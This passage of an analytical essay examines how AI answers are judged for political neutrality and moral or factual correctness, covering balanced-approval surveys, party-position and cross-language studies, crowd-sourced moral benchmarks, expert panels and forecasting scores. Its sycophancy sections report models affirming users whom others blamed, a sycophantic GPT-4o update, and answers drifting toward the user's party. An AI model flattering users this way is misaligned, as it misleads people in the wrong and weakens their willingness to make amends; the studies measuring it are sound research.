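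Hall warns that people may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. The three researchers don't think this explains their results, because most of their topics involve values that facts can't settle. This reasonably defends the overall finding, but answers about values also contain factual claims, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. A slant rating doesn't show whether a reader objected to an answer's values or to its evidence. Hall adds that a neutral tone can favour the status quo, and that companies may need to let some facts and principles outweigh perceptions of slant.

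### Balanced approval

Stray and colleagues ask whether people approve of an answer instead of which party it favours. They divide people by their position on the issue in question, so someone who opposes both abortion and the death penalty can be on the conservative side of one issue and the liberal side of the other. The neutral answer is the one with *maximum equal approval*:

$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left|s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\right|$$

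Here *x* is the user's question, *y* is a possible answer, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' average approval of it. The Pareto frontier, 𝒫(*x*), contains every answer that no other answer beats. One answer beats another if at least one side approves of it more and neither approves of it less. The formula picks the answer on this frontier with the smallest gap between the sides. If the choice weren't limited to the frontier, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

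This definition is based on the purpose of neutrality in conflict mediation, where a neutral party keeps the trust of both sides. Stray and colleagues would rather opponents share one source of information than each have their own, but they don't think every AI model has to be neutral.

To test the idea, they chose 20 divisive US issues and took ten questions on each from Reddit, ranging from neutral to highly charged. Five models answered in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0 is "strongly disagree", 0.5 is "neither agree or disagree" and 0.75 is "agree".

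| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
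| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

GPT's default answers had the largest gap of the five defaults, at 0.12. The balanced answers almost closed it, mainly by raising approval on the conservative side. Grok's gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but both sides liked its answers less. Grok's gap was also small only on average, since its answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

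These averages are more reliable than the result for any one issue. People on each side of an issue gave only about 90 ratings of each type of answer. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap on a single issue would have a margin of error of about ±0.09, so chance could easily determine which answer was rated most balanced. The average gap over 20 issues would have a margin of about ±0.02, much smaller than GPT's gap of 0.12.

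On average, both sides rated the balanced answer 0.06 lower than an answer that argued only for their own view. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among people who want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases and 14% among supporters of moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer because "There is no place for school vouchers, period." On such issues, a company that offered only balanced answers could lose users to a competitor whose answers took their side.

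The definition also depends on who counts as a side. The researchers chose issues with two large camps, but many questions have more, and representing every camp would make answers very long. They suggest including a position if enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible. Once included, a small side has as much influence on the result as a large one. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, though they accept that approval in proportion to each side's size would sometimes be better.

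### Whether a false answer can win

The formula doesn't account for truth, so a false answer can rank above an accurate one. Suppose someone asks whether the government should tax carbon emissions. An accurate answer says that the tax would reduce emissions and raise fuel prices, and it scores 0.62 with opponents and 0.70 with supporters. A soothing but false answer says that the tax would reduce emissions without raising any prices, and it scores 0.70 with both groups. The false answer ranks higher, and the accurate one isn't on the frontier, because it scores lower with opponents and no higher with supporters.

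Stray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by studying only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. An answer to a question of value can still contain a false claim. The researchers also expect people on each side to reject misleading arguments, which would push models towards accuracy, but they describe this as a hypothesis for future work.

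The hypothesis is plausible for a falsehood that helps one side, because the other side has a reason to object. It is much less plausible for a falsehood that reassures everybody or that few people would recognise. Participants in the study rated the answers without being asked to check them. Even so, about a quarter of the comments on the default answers they liked praised accuracy. A direct test would add a known falsehood to half of the balanced answers and measure whether approval fell.

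Until someone runs that test, it is safer to remove inaccurate answers first and compare approval only among the rest. This would also fit the federal order, which treats truth-seeking and neutrality as separate requirements. It would not help where the two sides disagree about the facts and a majority rejects the evidence.

### How the wording of the rating question matters

Participants rated each answer on five statements, including "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response includes my view". They also rated two statements about whether they would trust and use the AI. All seven ratings were correlated, and the main results were similar for each. Ratings of "This AI response is biased against my view" had the weakest correlation with the others, perhaps because it was the only statement where agreement meant a negative judgment of the answer.

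The wording did affect how much lower people rated balanced answers. Approval fell by up to 10% on average when people saw a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their side, but ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most. People thus thought an answer giving only their own side was about as fair as one giving both. A company that asked only conservatives whether its answers were fair could therefore get high marks for conservative propaganda. To detect the one-sidedness, it would need people on the other side to rate the same answers.

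Asking about slant can produce a different result from asking about approval. A model that refuses to discuss abortion favours neither party, so it could do well on perceived slant, but few people may approve of the refusal. OpenAI's models leaned furthest left in both studies, if we count only default answers in the later one. The results for xAI differed. Its models seemed strongly left-leaning to respondents in 2025, but Grok had almost no average gap in approval in 2026. The later study tested newer models, so the change could come from the models or the question.

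### Whether online panels represent each side

Stray and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. The liberal and moderate places filled within days. The researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. The final sample was mostly female, with an average age of 40.

The researchers average each side separately, so the number of people on each side has little effect on the scores. It matters more whether conservatives who take paid online surveys react to AI as other conservatives do. If the survey takers rated every answer 0.05 higher than conservatives in general would, the balanced answer's true scores would be 0.63 and 0.69. That gap would be half the one measured for GPT's default answers, and the balanced answer would no longer look neutral.

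Age, sex, ethnicity and employment had little effect on ratings, which is some reassurance that the sample's makeup didn't skew the results. But the sample could still differ from the public in unmeasured ways, such as familiarity with chatbots or trust in universities. Repeating part of the study with a randomly recruited panel would show whether such differences affect the ratings.

### Party positions in Sweden

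Parties publish their policies, so an evaluator can compare a model's output with them without paying for a survey. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues did this before Sweden's election of 13 September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They took 97 proposals, such as introducing a tax on flights, from online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. Six models then wrote about 148,000 essays, speeches and other texts on these proposals, using 77 templates.

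A language model classified each text on a scale from 2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The average over the neutrally worded requests gave the model's position, *b*. The quizzes supplied each party's position, *p*, which could be 2, 1, −1 or −2. The distance between a model and a party is then

$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|$$

Grok's texts, for example, averaged −0.46 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. That average is 1.54 from the Social Democrats' position of −2 and 2.46 from the Left Party's position of 2.

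All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grok stood out on particular issues, such as making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, which it favoured (1.22) while the other models averaged almost zero.

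Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), places most of the models near the middle of Swedish politics. The distances between models and parties are weak evidence for this. If a model wrote perfectly balanced texts and scored 0 on every proposal, its distance from each party would be the average strength of that party's positions, because no party can score 0. A party that mostly chose "agree" would appear closer to the model than one that mostly chose "completely agree", whatever they were agreeing with. GPT came close to this case, since on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were neutral.

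The requests may also have encouraged support for the proposals. One neutral request was for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.83 on average) and the conservative proposal to repeal the Gender Recognition Act (0.79). If models tend to support whatever they write about, they will seem closest to parties that agree with many of the quizzes' proposals. The classification of the texts is also uncertain, because the researchers had not yet finished checking it against human coders.

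Even with better measurements, the result would apply only to Sweden. In a similar American study that Bruinsma and colleagues cite, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A model could give the same answers in both countries and look centrist in one and left-wing in the other, because the parties' positions differ between the countries.

### When the language or the user changes

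An answer that both sides accept in English may not have a neutral equivalent in other languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, topic and language, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten written in response to a neutral request. They converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their content and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart. The neutral point is the average score of the neutral passages on the classifier's scale, which runs from −1 (against) to 1 (for).

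Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, compared with 12% for the choice of model. The direction of the difference between languages depended on the topic, so an evaluator couldn't correct for it by, for example, adding a fixed amount to every score in Greek. The pattern was similar across the 11 models, which suggests that switching to another company's model wouldn't remove it.

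But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic, by the same model and in the same language, mostly because the requests were worded differently. Language explained about 7% of all the variation. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so their word choice may explain some of the effect. The scale runs between a model's own arguments for and against a position, so it measures the model's consistency across languages, not whether readers of any language would find the model fair.

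Ratings by Americans reading English can't establish that a model is neutral in Spanish, so an agency that serves the public in both languages needs to test the model in both. In its memo, the Office of Management and Budget accepts that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks in several languages.

A chatbot's answers can also depend on who is asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment with 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the 2026 midterms. The users asked the same questions with and without the chatbot's memory of their past conversations. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two language models judged the slant, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

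The shift is small, but a larger one could invalidate a careless test of balanced approval. Suppose a company asks its users to rate the answers they personally received. If the chatbot gives conservatives conservative answers and liberals liberal ones, the company will measure high and equal approval from both groups because each is told what it wants to hear. Stray and colleagues avoided this by showing the same answers to people on both sides.

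## Majority opinion as a standard for moral and factual questions

An evaluator who uses the majority's view as an answer key treats everyone else as wrong, a judgment that balanced approval doesn't require. On some factual questions, we can check the majority's view against better evidence. Crime in the United States is a good test, because Gallup has asked the public about it since 1989 and the government measures it in two separate ways.

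### A false belief that lasted two decades

Gallup asks Americans whether the country has more or less crime than a year ago. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) compares their answers with official statistics. From 2005 to 2024, an average of 69% said crime had risen, although crime rates fell nearly every year. A majority gave this answer in every survey between 1989 and 2024 except those of 2000 and 2001. The United States has less crime now than in 2005, so the majority cannot have been right every year.

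Police records leave out unreported crimes, so Lopez and Graham also used a national survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered. In that survey, the rate of violent victimization in 2024 was about a third of the 1993 level. Public concern roughly followed the sharp rise in homicides in 2020 and their later fall, but most people still thought crime was rising in years when it was falling.

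More respondents would not have corrected this, because their errors had common causes. In October 2024, 64% said crime was rising nationally but only 49% said it was rising in their own area, according to Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing*. People can see some of what happens in their own area but must learn about the rest of the country from others. Politics also affected answers. Lopez and Graham found that people who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that crime was up. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that after the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans who said crime was up fell from 90% in 2024 to 35% in November 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 29% to 45%, even though crime was falling throughout.

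An answer key built from the 2024 poll would penalize an accurate model. In that poll, 64% said there was more crime, 29% said there was less, and 4% volunteered that the amount was about the same. Gallup later noted that, according to FBI data, crime fell 4.5% that year. The table shows how three models score against the majority answer and, using the OpinionQA formula, against the full distribution of answers among people who gave one.

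| Model's answer | Score against the majority | Score against the full split |
|---|---|---|
| Always "less" | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always "more" | 1 | 0.68 |
| Spread evenly over the three answers | 0.33 on average | 0.82 |

The model that agrees with the FBI comes last on both measures, and if it were 95% confident, it would also look badly overconfident. It could still correctly answer "64%" if asked what share of Americans thought crime had risen.

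### False balance

An evaluator might keep the poll out of the answer key but use it to decide which questions are contested, and expect a model to present both sides of those. Suppose a question counts as contested if at least a quarter of the public is on each side. The crime question would have qualified in 2024, when the gap between the parties was the largest Gallup had recorded. A model would then lose marks for simply reporting that crime had fallen, but pass if it gave a paragraph to each view. This rule rewards false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one.

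Public division can be a poor guide even to whether the evidence is settled. In 2023, 77% of Americans said crime had risen, so the rule would treat the question as uncontested and call for one confident answer. Yet Gallup points out that that year's federal statistics were mixed, with the FBI recording a fall and the Bureau of Justice Statistics no change. In 2025, only 49% said crime had risen, according to Semafor's *Fewer Americans say crime is a major problem, poll finds* (2025), so the rule would probably treat the question as contested and call for two sides, even though the evidence was now much clearer. Axios' *FBI* (2026) reports the biggest drop in violent crime in 90 years, and Asher notes that unreported crime fell as well.

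A better test would be whether people who know the evidence disagree. A model can still mention that many Americans think crime is rising, as long as it presents this as a fact about opinion. Some questions about crime, such as how much privacy people should give up to reduce it further, remain contested however clear the statistics are.

### How crowd judgments became moral answer keys

No official statistics record what is right or wrong, so researchers who wanted to test or train models on moral questions turned to the judgments of large numbers of ordinary people. One early source was the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, for example two elderly pedestrians or one child. By 2018, the site had collected about 40 million decisions. The Moral Machine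 was designed to study public opinion, but another project used the responses of 1.3 million visitors to build a system that chose for the car by simulating a vote.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, with instructions to avoid divisive topics such as capital punishment. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

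These filters make the labels more reliable, but they also limit what a score measures. A model that does well on ETHICS can recognize that taking cash from a wallet lying in the street is wrong. Its score doesn't show how it would handle questions that divide people, because the researchers removed them. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 divisive stories separately and tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish them from the clear ones. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the three models they tested, now long outdated, scored between 56% and 69%.

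A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi to give moral verdicts on situations that users described (*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021)). Its training data combined ETHICS with other collections of crowd judgments. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) explains that Delphi's approach was meant to be descriptive, although its dataset was supposed to serve as a "moral textbook". Much of the criticism of Delphi concerns this step from describing what people think to teaching what they should think.

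Researchers still use ETHICS, sometimes with more caution about what its labels mean. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 500 ETHICS items and explain their judgments. The researchers treat the majority label as a practical point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items.

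The models' reasons matched people's less closely. When a person and a model each chose the moral principles that made an action wrong, such as harm or a broken promise, on average 35% of the principles chosen by either were chosen by both. The figure for two people was only 42%, so the models didn't differ from people much more than people differed from one another. The three leading models were much more alike, at 69%, which is a good reason not to treat agreement among several models as independent support for a moral judgment.

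### Reddit verdicts as a test of flattery

Sycophancy is hard to measure when a user asks for personal advice, because the evaluator needs some idea of what an honest reply would be. Several recent studies use verdicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others say who was at fault. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 of these posts for ELEPHANT, a set of tests for flattery. They used the top comment as a proxy for the correct verdict, and chose the posts so that half the posters were judged at fault and half were not. In one post, someone had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish bags on a tree branch. The top comment blamed them, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up.

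Eight models, asked in two ways, cleared 42% of the posters whom the top comment had blamed. The table shows the results when the models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". The last row describes a hypothetical model.

| | Cleared posters whom Reddit blamed | Blamed posters whom Reddit cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 68% |
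| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% | 66% |
| Always blames the poster | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that blamed everybody would get the best score in the first column. Gemini looks much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it also blamed nearly half of the people whom Reddit had cleared. An evaluator needs both columns to tell whether a model recognizes fault well or is just harsh.

A larger study reports only the first kind of error for these posts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had collectively blamed. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the human consensus. The human figure is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. Individual people would score higher. If a fifth of commenters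 typically side with the writer, a randomly chosen commenter would score 20%, and the gap would be 31 points instead of 51. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold with other baselines, including the judgments of online crowd workers.

A mismatch shows only that the model and the Reddit verdict disagree about one person's account of a conflict. The model may be flattering the user, but it may also be lenient towards everyone, not just its users, or have weighed the same facts differently. Reddit may also be wrong. Cheng, Yu and colleagues call its verdicts "an imperfect proxy" and mention complaints both that the forum clears too many people and that it is too harsh. In a 2025 preprint of the larger study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues add that the human responses probably reflect American norms, and say their aim was to describe how common affirmation is, not to define how a model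 should behave.

Even a lopsided verdict may reflect fewer independent judgments than there are votes, because commenters can read what others have written. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 adults to judge dilemmas from the forum, showed some of them how Reddit users had split, and asked again. Participants who saw the split changed their judgment or became less confident in it 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% in a control group. The figure was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. If commenters react the same way, the first few comments could influence the final verdict.

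Evaluators can test for flattery without assuming that Reddit is right. A later version of ELEPHANT includes pairs of stories that describe the same conflict from each side, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 of these pairs. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong may be siding with whoever is asking, or its verdict may be that nobody was at fault, which the forum allows. An evaluator could separate these explanations by also presenting the conflict as an outsider would and asking who was to blame. If the model blames one person when an outsider asks but clears that person when they ask for themselves, it is adjusting its verdict to the user.

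The larger study also included three experiments, in which researchers randomly assigned 2,405 participants to receive replies that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Those who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that affirmation caused these changes.

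Whether a model's affirmation changes people for the worse depends on who was at fault. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had blamed in a conflict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, which nobody else had judged, and some of them may have been right not to apologize. Still, a model that affirms everyone is bound to mislead the users who are in the wrong, and we can see why that is a problem even without Reddit users' verdicts to identify them.

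### Whether approval measures moral expertise

Researchers can also evaluate moral advice by asking readers how good it is. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s "The Ethicist" column. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

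The word "perceived" in the paper's title is accurate, because the ratings measure how expert the advice seems to non-experts. Treating them as a measure of moral expertise assumes that lay readers can recognize the better advice. This is doubtful for dilemmas hard enough to send to an ethicist, because someone who has missed an important consideration is unlikely to mark down an answer that also misses it.

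Style could explain part of the preference. In a similar experiment, readers preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning to that of university students, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that they did so because of the model's style. The flattery experiments give a more direct reason for doubt. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones, even in the two experiments where the affirming replies contradicted Reddit's verdict. If Reddit was right about those conflicts, people gave higher ratings to worse advice. OpenAI had the same problem when users liked its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

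Dillion's raters read about other people's problems, so they had less reason to reward flattery. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4o could write moral advice that the public respects. It does not establish whether the advice was better than Appiah's. Testing that would require a standard other than readers' approval, such as a philosopher's list of the considerations a good answer should cover.

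### The argument from "is" to "ought"

There is a more basic objection to using any survey as a moral answer key. In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Applied to an answer key, the problem looks like this:

1. Most annotators judge that an action is wrong.
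2. What most annotators judge to be wrong is wrong.
3. Therefore, the action is wrong.

A survey can establish the first statement. The conclusion also depends on the second, which is a moral claim that adding more annotators cannot establish.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues make a related criticism in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argue that Delphi can only approximate the moral judgments of the people who supplied its training data. If Delphi labels an action wrong, that is at most evidence that those people would have called it wrong. But a user who asks whether to report a colleague may take the answer as advice.

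In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argue that a benchmark for how ethical a system is cannot exist. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to state whose values they are measuring. For instance, relabelling the ETHICS benchmark as a test of agreement with English-speaking crowd workers on uncontroversial cases would remove the unsupported step from what those workers think is right to what is right.

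The recommendation is sensible, but the claim of impossibility is too strong if it covers every practical test. An evaluator can openly state a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to hurt someone for fun, and test whether a model agrees. Almost everyone accepts that premise, and anyone who accepts it can use the test. The objection also applies to an answer key written by philosophers, which needs its own second premise, that what those philosophers judge to be wrong is wrong.

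### Whether shared judgments are evidence

One reply to the objection is that a widely shared moral judgment can be evidence without being proof. The strength of this reply depends on metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Some moral realists think that moral truths exist independently of our opinions and that people have some ability to recognize them. On that view, agreement among many people is evidence in the same way as agreement among many witnesses. Some relativists think that a community's standards determine what is right for its members, which would make a survey of that community very strong evidence, though only about that community. Error theorists think that there are no moral truths, so a survey cannot be evidence of any.

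John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi's design, gave moral judgments a more limited role. His procedure starts from judgments that competent people make carefully and under good conditions, and looks for principles that explain them. In his later work, the judgments can change if they conflict with principles that seem more convincing. A crowd worker's quick label is a poor substitute for such a judgment, and using labels as an answer key leaves no step for reconsidering them.

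Even for a moral realist, agreement is good evidence only to the extent that people judge independently. We know the public was wrong about crime because someone counted the crimes, but we have no comparable way to measure how much of the agreement on a moral question comes from a shared prejudice. Chen and colleagues likewise note of their Reddit verdicts that independent and diverse opinions don't by themselves make a collective moral judgment correct.

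Strict agreement filters can still admit moral judgments that most people later reject. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A dataset built in 1958 with ETHICS's 95% agreement threshold could easily have included such marriages as a clear example of wrongdoing. A moral realist could reply that the change shows people correcting their mistakes over time, but an evaluator in 1958 would still have had to score models against the consensus of that year.

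The reply works best for the simplest ETHICS items. The scenarios are easy to understand, workers relabelled them separately, and annotators in India gave the expected answer on 93.9% of the everyday morality items. A model that gets many of these wrong is worth investigating further. The reply is much weaker for Reddit verdicts, where voters hear only one side, can see one another's opinions and may have little in common with the user asking for advice.

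### Democratic legitimacy

Another reply is that majority opinion can be a fair standard even if the majority is wrong. People who disagree about morality may still need a common rule, and a fair vote gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. On this view, an AI company that must choose values for its models would do better to use the public's than its own.

This reply can't justify the crime answer key, because voters have the authority to decide how much to spend on the police, but their votes don't change the number of crimes. It also gives little support for relying on Reddit verdicts, since the forum's users have no authority over a stranger's quarrel and the other person in the quarrel never agreed to let them decide. The workers who labelled ETHICS were doing a paid task, and nobody had chosen them to represent the public or asked them to make rules for AI models.

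Self-driving cars are a better case for using majority opinion, because everyone shares the roads and a government has to decide what the cars may do. Even so, visitors to the Moral Machine were self-selected and were not casting binding votes. Democracies also limit what a majority can do to other people. Visitors tended to prefer saving the young over the old, but in 2017 a German government commission on automated driving had already rejected any choice between victims based on age. An evaluator who scored a car's software against the visitors' answers would mark it down for following the commission's rule.

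## Experts, outcomes, deliberation and weighted votes as sources of answers

When most voters share a mistake, as they did about crime, counting more votes doesn't help. An evaluator can instead ask experts to discuss their disagreements, wait for events to settle the question, use a voting rule that lets a minority win, or ask people again after they have studied the subject. All four take more time or money than a simple vote, and some suit questions about values better than others.

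### Experts who discuss their disagreements

In expert adjudication, several experts first label every item on their own. They then discuss the items they disagree on and record a joint decision. If they began with the discussion, some might follow a senior colleague, and nobody would know how much they had originally disagreed.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how discussion changed the majority vote of three retina specialists. The specialists graded photographs of the inside of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can damage sight, on a five-grade scale from no disease to the most advanced form. Their final consensus differed from their original majority vote on 113 of 1,813 usable photographs, and the consensus grade was more severe on 97 of those.

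According to the consensus, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. Individual specialists had identified between 74% and 82% of them, and the majority vote had identified 88%. The majority vote had missed the other 25, grading 22 of them as showing no disease at all.

The choice between the two standards also affected how much the researchers' AI model seemed to improve. The table shows the model's area under the ROC curve for detecting at least moderate disease.

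| Version of the model | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| With higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| With all improvements | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The last round of improvements gained 0.008 when measured against the majority vote and 0.026 when measured against the consensus. A developer who saw only the smaller figure might have dismissed the improvements as not worth the trouble. Part of the larger gain may have arisen because the researchers had tuned the final model using other photographs that specialists had adjudicated in the same way.

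Discussion helped the specialists find tiny lesions that some of them had overlooked and recognise marks that were only dust on the lens. It also led them to change the standard itself by agreeing on more precise definitions, because the official ones left grey areas between grades. Missing a lesion is a mistake, but the boundary between "moderate" and "severe" is partly a convention, and another panel might have drawn it elsewhere. The study had only one adjudicating panel, so it can't show how often two panels would reach the same consensus.

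The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so they never revisited one that all three had graded wrongly. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed about 1% of the cases of at least moderate disease. A shared blind spot would make that figure higher, and every such miss would stand as the correct answer in the consensus. An evaluator can check for this problem by adding a random sample of the unanimous items to the discussion.

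Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time. Krause and colleagues used it for their test set and for the 3,737 photographs used to tune the model, but trained the model on 1.7 million photographs whose grades took less time to produce.

### What physicians' agreement rates measure

Recent medical benchmarks use larger panels. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. Most of these cases have several acceptable answers, so 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, on their balance of benefit and harm. Three physicians rated each action. An AI model loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a valuable one. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

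Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings were 95.5% concordant. Ratings of an action were concordant if they were no more than two points apart, so a 7, an 8 and a 9 on the nine-point scale of the method they adapted would count as agreement. The figure covers actions rated appropriate or inappropriate, and physicians would probably agree less about borderline ones.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, used a harder test and found less agreement. Two separate panels judged whether 11 models' answers met the same criteria, each making 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. One panel had 90 physicians, most still in training, and the other had 45 who were more senior. Agreement between the panels averaged 0.77 on a version of F1 that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

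Agreement also depended on which model the physicians were judging. The panels agreed poorly (below 0.6) on about 6% of cases for each of the three models with the highest agreement, including GPT-5.2, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A different panel could therefore change some models' scores much more than others. Reporting only the average agreement would hide this, and readers might trust a small difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 too much.

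### Choosing experts in a divided field

Nearly everyone accepts medical licences and specialist qualifications as a way to choose a panel of physicians. Credentials are less useful when the qualified people disagree about the basics. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. At least some of them had to be wrong, and their credentials didn't show which.

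In such a field, the choice of panel can decide the answer. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 15% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion. The specialists know the arguments best, and studying them may have changed some minds. Believers may also be more likely to choose the subject. An evaluator who wants an answer key from "the experts" could easily defend using either group, but could get opposite majorities from them.

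Asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to choose experts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked online workers to predict 110 races in the 2018 US elections. The majority vote was right on 79% of the races for the whole sample, 77% for people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, and 80% for those who did best on a political quiz. The self-declared experts were right on only two or three fewer races than the other groups, but this gives no reason to prefer them.

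A quiz removes people who don't know the subject, but members of every school of thought can pass it. If the field makes checkable predictions, past accuracy is a better guide. Otherwise, an evaluator can recruit from each main school and publish how each one voted. The evaluator still has to decide how many seats each school gets, and a single label based on the panel's majority would mostly reflect that decision.

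### Questions that events settle

If a question concerns the future, an evaluator can collect the models' answers now and score them when the outcome is known. Researchers commonly use the Brier score,

$$(f-o)^2$$

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of forecasting, points out that an uninformed forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

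Suppose an evaluator had asked four models in October 2024 how likely it was that the FBI would report more crime for 2024 than for 2023. The FBI later reported a fall, so *o* is 0.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95%, from a model that is sure the majority is right | 0.90 |
| 64%, the share of Americans who said crime was up | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

The model that agrees with the eventual statistics now comes first. Against the answer key made from Gallup's poll, it would have come last.

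The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards forecasters for reporting their actual uncertainty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 for claiming to be certain it will happen. By contrast, a calibration test against majority labels can push a model towards false certainty.

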